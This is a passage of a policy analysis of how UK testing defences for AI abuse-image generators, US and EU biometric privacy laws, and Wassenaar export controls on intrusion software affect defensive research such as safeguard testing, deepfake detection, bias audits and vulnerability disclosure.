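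Ministers can provide defences only to the offences listed in section 112, and section 66I is not among them. Suppose they authorise a laboratory to fine-tune an open model so that it undresses people in photographs, to measure how little effort this takes. They could protect the laboratory from a charge of creating the images but not from a charge of making the generator. They could, however, provide a defence if the same laboratory built a generator of child abuse images, although that is the more serious offence.

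The laboratory would have to rely on section 66I's own defences. One covers crime prevention, and another covers people who took all reasonable steps to stop anyone from using the generator to make images without the subject's consent. A team that worked only with adult volunteers and kept the model on an isolated computer would have a good case under both. Its defence would be harder if it sent the model to another laboratory so that the results could be checked, because supplying a generator is also an offence and the team would have to show that it had guarded against misuse by the recipient.

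The omission does less damage than a similar gap for CSAM would, because adults can consent to take part in a test. Section 66I also does not forbid possession, so a researcher can download an existing "nudifying" model without committing this offence. But authorisation is supposed to spare testers from having to prove their good purpose in court, and it would not do so for this offence.

Ministers can correct the list by regulations. In the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the Home Office justified this power partly by the risk that legislation "inadvertently fails" to update the list when it creates a new offence. The omission of section 66I may be such a mistake. Mai and colleagues describe the testing defence as including NCII, but it does not yet cover the tools that generate the images, only the images themselves.

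The list omits two more of the Act's new offences. They concern realistic pornographic images of sex between relatives, and of sexual activity involving someone who is, or is pretending to be, under 16. Neither offence was in force on 25 August 2026. If they take effect before ministers amend the list, a test of a model's safeguards against pornography could produce images that the authorisation does not cover.

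### Why the government chose approval in advance

The Home Office said in a memorandum dated 12 November 2025 that, under existing law, companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether an AI system can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or NCII. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in the House of Lords, told peers that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*.

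The IWF, a charity that deals with the material every day, confirmed the same problem (IWF, 2025). But the memorandum gives no examples of tests that companies abandoned, so, like the Stanford interviews in the United States, it shows that the legal obstacle exists but not how much work it prevented.

The government could have responded with a general defence for anyone who tests in good faith. The memorandum does not discuss that option directly, but the Home Office wanted to control who may test because the underlying offences are grave and the material is sensitive. Officials wanted to set technical conditions and to be able to punish an approved tester who ignored them. They also expected AI to change too quickly for Parliament to write those conditions into the Act. Regulations would let the government revise the rules and approve new testers promptly.

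Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they will have no vote on who receives an authorisation or on what terms. The Home Office regards those decisions as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". That is reasonable for details such as how to secure a computer, but less so when the choice of testers determines whether anyone outside the industry can check a company's claims about its own model.

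A large advantage of approval in advance is that an engineer with written authorisation knows before starting that the work is lawful, provided they keep to the conditions, whereas one relying on a purpose defence finds out only after being charged.

### From announcement to operation

The government announced the testing defence on 12 November 2025. According to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers. A group of experts would help design safeguards against leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

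The announcement highlighted that the IWF had acted on twice as many reports of AI-generated CSAM, up from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025. Each report concerns a webpage, which may contain many images. The number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, although more of them showed the most severe forms of abuse. IWF (2026) later gave clearer evidence of growth, reporting that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and urged the European Union to act.

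The Bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* factsheets page. Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June. This gave ministers the power to make regulations but did not give any tester a defence. In November, Mai and colleagues reported that the government was still working to implement the defence. It does not appear to have published draft regulations or named any testers since.

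Section 72 had also not taken effect by 25 August, and will do so only when ministers choose a date. The delay gives them a chance to have authorised testers ready before the ban on child abuse image generators begins. If they start the ban first, researchers who already hold specialised models will have to rely on the crime-prevention defence or delete them. For general image models, the delay only hinders testing, because the older offence of making CSAM already applies to anyone who tests them.

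### Who can test, and who has to

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan but objected that companies could ignore it. In the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025), its policy manager Rani Govender argued that testing "cannot be optional" and that developers should have a legal duty to use the new provision. Section 111 contains no such duty, so, like the American safe harbour proposals, it helps only companies that want to test.

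A compulsory scheme would need far more testers than the government seems to have in mind. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* refers to authorising "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. If every developer had to test its models but only a few could do so lawfully, the rest would have to hire an authorised organisation. That could work, and fewer people would handle the images, but the authorised organisations would need enough staff to avoid delaying releases.

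In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Baroness Doocey raised a broader concern about how easily the Bill's measures could keep pace with technology. For the testing defence, the government's answer is that ministers can revise the conditions and the list of offences without a new Act. The omission of section 66I shows that this power is useful, but only if somebody notices what is missing and acts on it.

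Academics are in a weaker position than companies. Section 111 does not prevent ministers from authorising a university, but AISI mentions academics only as experts who will advise on the conditions and does not include them in its examples of testers. Without authorisation, academics will have to keep using proxies, such as adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children, which have the same kind of limits as the test with children in glasses.

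Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised organisations could repeat academics' experiments on real CSAM and report whether the results hold. A university could then develop a detector without handling CSAM itself, but it would depend on an outside body that has its own priorities and may be a company with an interest in the outcome.

Fees and security requirements that a large company can manage may be too much for a small developer with ten employees. Such a firm might start from a larger company's model that an authorised team has already tested, but the model would need testing again after fine-tuning. AISI and Thorn have published a protocol that recommends other measures to developers and hosting platforms, including monitoring and access controls. Small firms can adopt these without authorisation, but the protocol gives them no legal protection if they test for CSAM themselves.

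A British authorisation could protect an American developer's team in London, but colleagues in California who repeated the test, or received the images it produced, would still be subject to US federal law.

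## Face and voice data: biometric laws and deepfake detection

Unlike the bans on CSAM, laws on face and voice data usually allow research if the people concerned consent. These laws restrict faceprints and voiceprints, numerical descriptions that software computes from a picture of a face or a recording of a voice and that are precise enough to tell one person from another. The laws hinder defensive researchers when they need data about people who have not consented or never would, such as fraudsters.

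### Who needs a faceprint or voiceprint

Most detectors of deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered pictures, videos and recordings of people) look for traces that the forging software leaves in the pixels or sound, and do not try to recognise anyone. Their developers therefore mainly need many reliably labelled real and fake recordings. But these detectors often start by finding the face and marking the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, and a plaintiff could argue that this amounts to scanning the face's geometry.

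Other defences depend on identifying a person. To judge whether a video really shows a particular politician, software can compare the face with authentic footage. Telephone fraud systems do something similar with voices. Mehta's *Is Your Voiceprint Protected?* describes how Pindrop, an American security company, allegedly turned each caller's voice into a voiceprint and used it to confirm that the caller owned the account.

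Audits of face recognition need faceprints too. To check whether a product makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, an auditor has to run it on faces from every group, and the product computes a faceprint from each picture.

### Consent and damages in Illinois

The Illinois *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a private organisation to get a person's written release before obtaining their voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. The organisation must first tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data when the original purpose has ended or three years after the person's last interaction with the organisation, whichever comes first. This deadline is awkward for researchers, who may want to keep a dataset longer so that others can check their results.

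The Act also forbids organisations from selling or otherwise profiting from biometric data. An organisation may disclose a faceprint with the person's consent, but the ban on profit has no such exception. A company that paid volunteers for their faceprints could therefore break the law by selling the collection, even if every volunteer had agreed to the sale.

Photographs are not biometric identifiers under the Act, so a researcher can download them without breaking it. Measuring the faces in them is riskier. IBM argued in one lawsuit that the exclusion also covers data drawn from photographs, but the judge was not persuaded, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*.

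People can bring their own lawsuits over violations. They may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if greater, plus legal fees. The Illinois Supreme Court had held that every scan counted as a new violation, so an employer who scanned workers' fingerprints daily could face ruinous claims. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. A federal appeals court ruled on 1 April 2026 that the limit also applies to lawsuits already pending, according to McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses* (2026).

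The amendment helps researchers much less than it helps employers, because a dataset typically contains a few pictures each of many people. If a laboratory negligently made faceprints of 20,000 Illinois residents without releases, damages could still reach $20 million, or $100 million if a court found the laboratory reckless.

The Act contains no general exemption for research or security work. It exempts government bodies and their contractors, and financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal privacy law. A bank's fraud team can therefore keep voiceprints of people who have tried to defraud its customers, but a telephone company in Illinois would need a written release from each of those people to recognise them the same way. This is the clearest example of how the Act could block defensive work, although there is no well-documented case of a company abandoning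 such a project because of it.

The legislature had a serious reason to require consent. People cannot replace a face or voice the way they can replace a stolen card number, so a leaked database may expose them for life. A database stolen from a security company would be just as dangerous as one stolen from an advertiser.

### A security company that counted as a financial institution

In 2019, Illinois residents who had phoned the financial company John Hancock sued Pindrop and Amazon Web Services. John Hancock routed its calls through Amazon's call-centre service, and Pindrop checked the callers' voices. The callers said nobody had obtained their written consent.

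Amazon and Pindrop both won. On 12 May 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Pindrop was itself a financial institution. The ABA Banking Journal's *Third Circuit affirms dismissal of BIPA claims against Amazon and Pindrop* (2026) explains that the Illinois exemption uses a federal definition that includes businesses closely related to banking. Federal Reserve regulations put identity checks for financial transactions in that category.

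Amazon's main defence was that the calls were handled outside Illinois. Amazon processed them in Virginia, Pindrop checked them from Georgia, and John Hancock operated from Massachusetts. The judges held that the Illinois Act did not apply because the alleged misconduct had not occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Mehta adds that Amazon had not collected the voiceprints itself.

The ruling is precedential, according to Morgan Lewis' *3rd Circ. Says Financial Services Rule Thwarts Privacy Suit* (2026), so federal trial courts in that circuit must follow it, but Illinois state courts need not. In a related dispute, a federal judge refused to block a lawsuit against Amazon in Illinois state court, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon can't block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed*.

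Pindrop's victory is therefore of limited use to other fraud-detection companies. The court found Pindrop exempt because it was authenticating the customers of a financial company. It did not hold that fighting fraud excuses a company from getting consent, so the same software checking callers to an online shop might not qualify. The lawsuit also took about seven years to reach this result, a considerable burden for a company whose conduct was exempt all along.

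### Photographs collected to reduce bias

IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, a set of about a million photographs from the sharing site Flickr, led to a longer series of lawsuits. According to ID Tech Wire, IBM had planned to use 36,000 images but expanded the set to represent a wider range of races, genders and ages. IBM offered the data free to other developers. The dataset allegedly included measurements of each face, which is why the Illinois Act could apply to it.

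In 2020, Illinois residents sued IBM and four companies that had allegedly obtained the data. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* and Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* report how the cases ended:

| Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| IBM and FaceFirst | Both sides agreed to dismissal |
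| Microsoft and Amazon | The companies won summary judgment in October 2022 |
| Google | The company won in March 2024, but the plaintiffs revived part of the case that December, and the parties settled in 2025 on undisclosed terms |

Microsoft and Amazon had downloaded the data to see whether it would help their products work for a more diverse range of people, then decided not to use it. The judge found too little connection with Illinois. Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022) notes that even storing the data in an Illinois data centre would not have changed this, because the Act regulates how a company acquires data, not how it stores it in encrypted form afterwards.

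The plaintiffs also claimed that the companies had unjustly enriched themselves, but this failed partly because employees had not used the facial measurements or trained any product on the data. Researchers who found the dataset useful would have had a weaker defence against this claim than those who gave up on it. A laboratory in Chicago would also have lacked the geographical defence.

These suits raised the cost of research into bias, but no court ruled that the research itself was illegal. Amazon said that only three of its research scientists had evaluated the dataset, according to Biometric Update's *Similar arguments to have biometric data privacy suits thrown out*. Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment* describes more than two years of active litigation before the companies asked for summary judgment. Amazon can afford that much litigation over a small experiment,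 but most universities would probably decide not to download the data, though how many did so is unknown.

### Exemptions for AI training and security in Texas

Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose. In 2025, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* added two exemptions that are useful to defenders.

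The first exemption covers biometric data involved in developing, training or evaluating AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a particular person. The second covers AI developed or deployed to prevent, detect or respond to security incidents, identity theft, fraud and other deceptive or illegal activity, and has no similar restriction on identifying individuals. A telephone company could therefore use AI to recognise repeat fraudsters by voice without their consent, which the Illinois Act would not allow.

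An ordinary deepfake detector fits both exemptions. A bias audit fits them less well, because face recognition products exist to identify individuals. If an auditor tests a product that the police already use, the exemption for evaluating AI may not apply, and bias is not a security incident or fraud. The auditor could argue that the test does not identify anyone for a practical purpose, but the text does not settle this.

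Texas also limits the exemptions. If a company captures biometric data to train AI and later uses it for another commercial purpose, the normal destruction rules and penalties apply. A company also may not treat a photograph's presence on the internet as consent unless the person in it made it public. The attorney general enforces the law, so a researcher in Texas does not face the class actions that make mistakes expensive in Illinois.

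### What the EU's AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act has three bans that could affect this research. They concern:

- AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV;
- AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- AI systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by sensitive traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

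The EU's ban on untargeted scraping of faces applies to databases for recognising people. Deepfake researchers often collect large numbers of faces from the internet, but the European Commission's guidelines exclude image collections for training or testing AI "where the persons are not identified", according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). A detector that only looks for signs of forgery can therefore be trained on scraped faces without breaking this ban.

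A detector that recognises public figures needs a database of named faces, which its developer could not fill by scraping faces indiscriminately. Freshfields explains that the guidelines treat targeted image searches as outside the ban, so the developer could still search for pictures of particular people.

The Act bans sorting people by race but allows people to label and filter biometric datasets that they acquired lawfully. Without this exception, the ban could have seriously hindered bias audits, which require auditors to compare groups. Whether an audit can go ahead therefore depends mostly on how the auditor obtained the pictures.

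The emotion ban probably has little effect on detector research, even though facial expressions can affect detectors' accuracy. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on faces with eight expressions. One detector's accuracy fell from 67% on neutral faces to 60% on contemptuous ones. Labelling an actor's expression for such a test does not involve monitoring employees or students. A product that monitored staff video calls and used inferred emotions to help detect forgeries would be much harder to defend under the ban.

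### When the research exclusions stop applying

The AI Act also excludes some research from its rules entirely. Article 2(6), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, whatever the system's eventual purpose, but not testing in real-world conditions.

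For a deepfake detector, the two provisions work roughly as follows:

| Stage | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
| A university builds a detector purely for research | Applies | Applies during development |
| A company trains a detector that it plans to sell | Does not apply | Applies |
| The company tries the detector on a website's live uploads | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A newsroom starts using the detector to check videos | Does not apply | Does not apply |
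| The company develops a new version, trained on newer fakes | Does not apply | Probably applies until it tests the new version in real conditions or releases it |

The exclusions therefore end when developers most need to learn how well a detector works on real uploads. They then have to comply with the Act, but losing an exclusion does not itself make the detector illegal. A detector that only looks for signs of forgery does nothing that the three bans forbid, and there is no documented case of these bans stopping a deepfake detector.

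Article 2(8) helps outside auditors less, because it stops covering a face recognition product once the product is on sale. The exclusions also leave data protection law in place, so a team in the EU needs a legal basis to make faceprints from the first day, even if the AI Act does not yet apply to its work.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

Suppose a deepfake detector flags genuine videos of Black people as fake more often than those of white people. To discover this, the developer needs to know the race of the people in the test videos, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

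The EU extended this permission in July 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists the extension among the changes for providers (organisations that develop AI systems) and deployers (those that use them). The processing must still be strictly necessary. The extension should help companies check their own detectors, but an academic auditor who neither supplies nor deploys the system cannot assume that it applies. Nobody can use it to collect sensitive data merely to make a detector more accurate overall.

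### Whether consented data is enough

Defenders could avoid most of these problems by paying people to take part. Facebook paid 3,426 actors for its Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset. DeeperForensics, another dataset, filmed 100 paid actors with varied lighting, head positions and expressions, then put their faces onto people in YouTube videos. Such recordings have reliable labels, and the actors know what they have agreed to.

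Deepfakes made for research may not resemble the ones people encounter. To find out how much this matters, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from suspicious material that people had flagged on social media or submitted to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The team labelled each item as real or fake by tracing its source and looking for signs of manipulation.

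They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On average, the AUC of freely available detectors was about half as high on this material as on the datasets their developers had used. The researchers then fine-tuned the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. These are the results for one detector of each type:

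| Detector | AUC on earlier datasets | AUC on circulating material | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The improvement is good evidence that realistic training data helps, but it may overstate the benefit because the training and test items came from the same collection. The audio results are less reliable than the others because the team sometimes used commercial detectors to help label recordings.

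Commercial detectors did better, with the best reaching 78% accuracy on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The fine-tuned video and audio detectors came close to these figures, so Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage may come mainly from their training data. For images, the design of the detector also matters. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that simple detectors built on general-purpose vision models can perform nearly as well as the best commercial one.

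Newer tests have found the same weakness. Yang and colleagues tried eight detectors on videos from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, and one detector's accuracy fell from 99% to 69%. Training detectors on the team's own, more varied dataset generally improved results on the social media videos. *DF26* (2026) used recent AI generators to make videos of people speaking in public, and several detectors performed little better than chance on them.

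Consent does not seem to be the main cause of these failures. FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, two of the datasets most often used to train detectors, consist of altered YouTube videos, and detectors trained on them also do badly. When Yang and colleagues covered test videos with watermarks, subtitles and other clutter, detectors trained on those two datasets averaged between 52% and 60% accuracy. Detectors trained on DeeperForensics, which uses paid actors, averaged about 70%. The comparison is rough because the test videos differed, but it gives no reason to think that paid actors make worse training material.

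The larger problem is that the datasets are old and lack the clutter found in social media posts. Developers can lawfully fix much of this by using the latest deepfake software on volunteers and adding that clutter. Yang and colleagues found that adding clutter to the training data improved accuracy on real-world videos by about 5%. Some new generators can also create a speaker from a written description, so developers can produce those fakes without using anyone's face.

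Developers still need deepfakes that are already circulating to test their detectors, and nobody can get consent from everyone whose likeness a stranger has used. Biometric law has not prevented researchers from collecting these deepfakes, at least when they store recordings and do not make faceprints. Chandra and colleagues list the cost of labelling, human error and the speed at which data goes out of date as the main difficulties, but not biometric law. They limit access to verified researchers because forgers could use the collection to learn how to evade detectors.

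Consent is easier to get for identity-based detectors than for bias audits. A politician or a bank's chief executive has good reason to supply a reference faceprint if it helps to expose fakes. Bias auditors need many people from each group, in ordinary photographs as well as studio ones. Paying enough volunteers is possible, but the companies whose products need checking can afford it more easily than independent researchers can.

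## Export controls on intrusion software

An export control lets people make and keep a hacking tool but requires a government licence to send it abroad. This is milder than the bans on child abuse image generators, but it can still obstruct security research, because the person who finds a flaw in a program often lives in a different country from the company that can fix it. In 2013 a group of governments agreed to control the trade in spyware, but their wording also covered much of the ordinary exchange between security researchers. They corrected the text in 2017, and the United States brought the new version into force in 2022.

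### What governments agreed in 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of just over 40 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods each should control. It cannot bind its members, who apply its control lists through their own laws. Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the Arab Spring revealed how repressive governments used Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the control lists.

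To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or divert a program from its normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside.

Intrusion software itself is not on the control list. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* gives the reason: controlling malware directly would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples of it. The members instead controlled what people use to make and run it:

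- systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software;
- software specially designed for the same purposes;
- "technology", meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software.

Export controls on intrusion software were a sensible idea, but they define it by techniques that honest programmers use every day. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software...*, give the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts and redirects running programs. Engineers use it to patch security holes and monitor software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, also installed itself by altering the operating system's normal execution path. The definition excludes debuggers and a few other kinds of tool, but Bratus and colleagues argue that no short list of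 exceptions could cover everything defenders use.

They proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. This definition is closer to what makes spyware harmful, and it would spare a tester working with the owner's consent. But a spyware company might be able to keep the tool that breaks into a phone outside the controls by selling it separately from the tool that sends out the data. The Wassenaar members kept their own definition.

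### A researcher writes to a foreign company

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a router made by a German company. To prove the flaw matters, the researcher writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. This one gets past the router's protections and makes the router run a harmless program. The researcher emails the exploit to the company with a note explaining how it works and how to make it reliable.

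The exploit meets both parts of the definition, since it defeats a protection and makes the router run outside instructions. Sending the code alone would not need a licence, because the list does not control intrusion software itself. But the list does control technical information for developing intrusion software, and the note is that kind of information. If the researcher also sent a program that generates similar exploits for other router models, so that the company could check them all, that program would probably be controlled too.

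US officials read the wording similarly. In 2015 they published answers to common questions, which Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, reproduces and criticises. They said that a researcher could privately send an exploit to a foreign company without a licence, but that information accompanying it might be controlled. Researchers could freely explain what caused a flaw and how to find it, but not how to build an exploit that reliably defeats a system's protections. Bratus replies that companies need this last explanation most. Without it, a company may block only the exploit it received, leaving the underlying weakness in place.

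Export rules did not apply to information that the Boston researcher had published or was sending to the company for publication. The researcher could therefore post the full explanation online, where criminals would read it, but might need a licence to send it confidentially to the only company able to fix the router.

### The American proposal of May 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed the American version of the controls in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal required a licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau stated that the controls would cover penetration testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

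US export law contains many licence exceptions, which let exporters ship certain items without applying for a licence. The bureau proposed to withhold nearly all of them from the new items, including the exception for mass-market software. The main one left was for exports to or on behalf of the US government. A company would have needed a licence to send a testing tool even to its own foreign office.

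The bureau would by default refuse a licence for any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides deep in a system and alters how it behaves, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Bratus objects that antivirus programs also use rootkit techniques, and that any newly discovered flaw is a zero-day to somebody.

The proposal was less severe than its missing exceptions suggest. The bureau expected to issue broad licences for certain users and destinations, and it promised favourable treatment for many US subsidiaries and for business partners in some allied countries. It believed encryption rules already covered most of the products. It admitted it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

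The proposed rule received almost 300 comments. According to Hinck, the security companies Symantec and FireEye argued that its definition of intrusion software covered legitimate products that hook into a system to modify its code, and that the controls would make it harder to share information about flaws.

Bratus described the effect on a university laboratory. US rules treat giving controlled information to a foreign citizen inside the country as a "deemed export", and many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign. Some of the team's research also relied on access to "smart grid" devices, used in electricity networks, which manufacturers had granted on condition that the team keep the details private, so it could not rely on the freedom to publish. Antivirus engines run suspicious programs in sealed environments called sandboxes to see what the programs do. The wording of the controls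 also seemed to cover these, because a sandbox has to communicate with the malware.

Bratus quotes another example from Iván Arce, a co-founder of the security company Core Security Technologies. An administrator at a US company's foreign subsidiary learns of a new flaw and wants to check 3,000 devices for it. The head office owns a suitable testing tool but needs a licence to send it. Getting the licence could take days or weeks, and attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

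These comments explain convincingly how the rule would have worked, but they are predictions, because it never took effect. Bratus identifies research that the controls would have hindered but reports no abandoned projects. Researchers in the European Union faced a more immediate risk, because the EU had added intrusion software to its own control list by 2015, before anyone had corrected the text.

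### The case for controlling spyware

Human rights groups had good reasons to want controls. In July 2015, while the American consultation was still open, leaked documents showed who had been buying from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), written jointly with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups, lists clients in countries including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. Victims had tried suing surveillance companies, with uncertain results. Under a licensing system, officials could consider the buyer and the likely use before a sale, and governments would learn what their companies were selling.

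The same groups nevertheless opposed the American draft, and their comments are the most useful responses because they wanted the policy to succeed. They argued that spyware companies have few customers, nearly all of them government agencies, whereas security tools sell widely to private users. The bureau could therefore restore the mass-market exception, issue broad licences for testing tools going to non-governmental users, and control technical information only when it was going to a government or meant for military or police use. These changes would have exempted the Boston researcher's note while still controlling Hacking Team's sales.

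Privacy International, which had campaigned for the controls, reported that the officials who drafted them never intended to cover legitimate research tools. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security the same. Privacy International thought the words "specially designed" would exclude tools that could be used for intrusion but were not designed for it. It also warned that the controls might cover penetration testing products, and that each state would decide how to interpret the text. The American draft justified both warnings, and the negotiators' intentions gave researchers little protection once different officials had to apply the text.

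### Repairing the text

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal and, after further criticism from Congress, decided to seek changes to the Wassenaar text itself. This remedy was more thorough because it would help researchers in every member state, but all the members had to agree to it. In December 2016 the American negotiators failed to get that agreement, even though technical experts from the security industry had joined their team, but they succeeded a year later.

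The members made three main changes in December 2017. They changed the control on tools that "operate" or "communicate with" intrusion software to cover tools for its "command and control" instead, a phrase that better describes how an attacker directs spyware. They excluded software that only provides basic updates. Most importantly for the Boston researcher, they exempted technical information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

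Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting or communicating it to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, in order to fix it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it. Both exemptions depend on who receives the information and why, so the researcher may now send the note to the router company but cannot rely on the exemptions to send it to an interested friend abroad. The members added that governments could still check whether people were complying.

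The United States then took almost four more years to publish a rule based on the new text, *Information Security Controls* (2021), in the Federal Register. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, eight years and three months after the original agreement, and the bureau amended it that May. During that time, American researchers worried about a rule that did not bind them. The delay probably hurt the human rights groups more, because the United States had no dedicated control on the tools behind commercial spyware in those years, although its encryption rules covered some of them.

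### Who may receive what under the American exception

The 2022 rule controls the same kinds of items as the 2015 proposal but adds a broad licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Exporters decide for themselves whether they qualify, which depends on the recipient and the country (eCFR, *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*).

The strictest conditions apply to countries that the United States lists for national security concerns or arms embargoes. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) names China, Venezuela and Vietnam among them. A wider group, including Israel and Taiwan, faces restrictions mainly on exports to government bodies. The table shows how the rule applies when an American wants to send a controlled intrusion tool to recipients in three countries.

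| Recipient | Germany | Israel | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank, insurer, hospital or US company's subsidiary | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| A private software company, to fix a flaw in its product | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| A private company or researcher, for other purposes | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| The national incident response team, to deal with an attack | No licence | No licence | Licence |
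| Another government agency | No licence | Licence | Licence |

The Israeli police are a partial exception to the last row. They may receive traces of an attack found on the systems of a bank or another favoured organisation for their investigation. ACE does not cover exports to embargoed countries, and other sanctions may block a sale that ACE would allow.

These conditions apply to tools. The control does not cover technical information shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, even with a government body, though sanctions may still apply. An American could therefore explain a flaw to China's national response team to get it fixed, but would need a licence to send the team a controlled tool for testing the flaw.

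"Government" here includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, state research institutes, and telephone companies in which a government controls at least 25% of the votes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* describe an American who plans to train a private partner's security staff in a country subject to the strictest controls. The training is allowed, but if a few local officials join the class, the American needs a licence to share the controlled material.

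In every country, exporters also cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission. Penetration testers meet this condition because they work with permission, but a company selling software for secretly reading people's phones does not, so it has to apply for a licence even if the customer is a friendly government. The condition separates the two trades better than the definition of intrusion software does, because it depends on consent rather than programming technique.

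Many penetration testing products contain encryption, which puts them under the encryption rules and a different licence exception. Originally, an exporter could have avoided the consent requirement by adding encryption to a tool. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2022), closed this gap by adding the same requirement to the encryption exception for these products.

The controls do not cover exploits or published information. A tester needs no licence to run software from a server in the United States against a foreign client's network, because the software never leaves the country. Taking the tools abroad on a laptop usually needs no licence either, under an older exception for people who travel with the tools of their trade.

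### Whether the repair worked

The revised rule solved most of the problem for researchers. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advised the American negotiators, welcomed the 2017 changes as fixes for the industry's complaints. The 2021 rule received 12 comments, down from almost 300 in 2015. The bureau had dealt with the strongest objections, though some people may also have tired of the subject. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a disclose.io newsletter for security researchers, describes the changes as a success and credits the technical experts who took part in the negotiations.

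Some of the remaining complaints were reasonable. Researchers often share information about attacks before anyone has a particular flaw to fix, and commenters wanted the exemptions to cover this. The bureau refused, saying that much of what they described, such as the tactics attackers use, was not controlled anyway. That leaves no protection for a smaller group of researchers who privately exchange methods for building exploits to study a whole class of attacks. They can share these methods freely with colleagues in Germany but need a licence to share them with colleagues in China, unless they intend to publish the research or another exception applies.

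Another commenter warned that companies would have to investigate whether a foreign researcher worked for a government before discussing a flaw with them. The bureau accepted that this would sometimes be necessary, but kept the requirement because a restricted government could otherwise obtain tools through a consultant. The bureau has the better argument about tools, but the burden still falls hardest on small firms and individuals, who have no export lawyers to check a stranger's employer.

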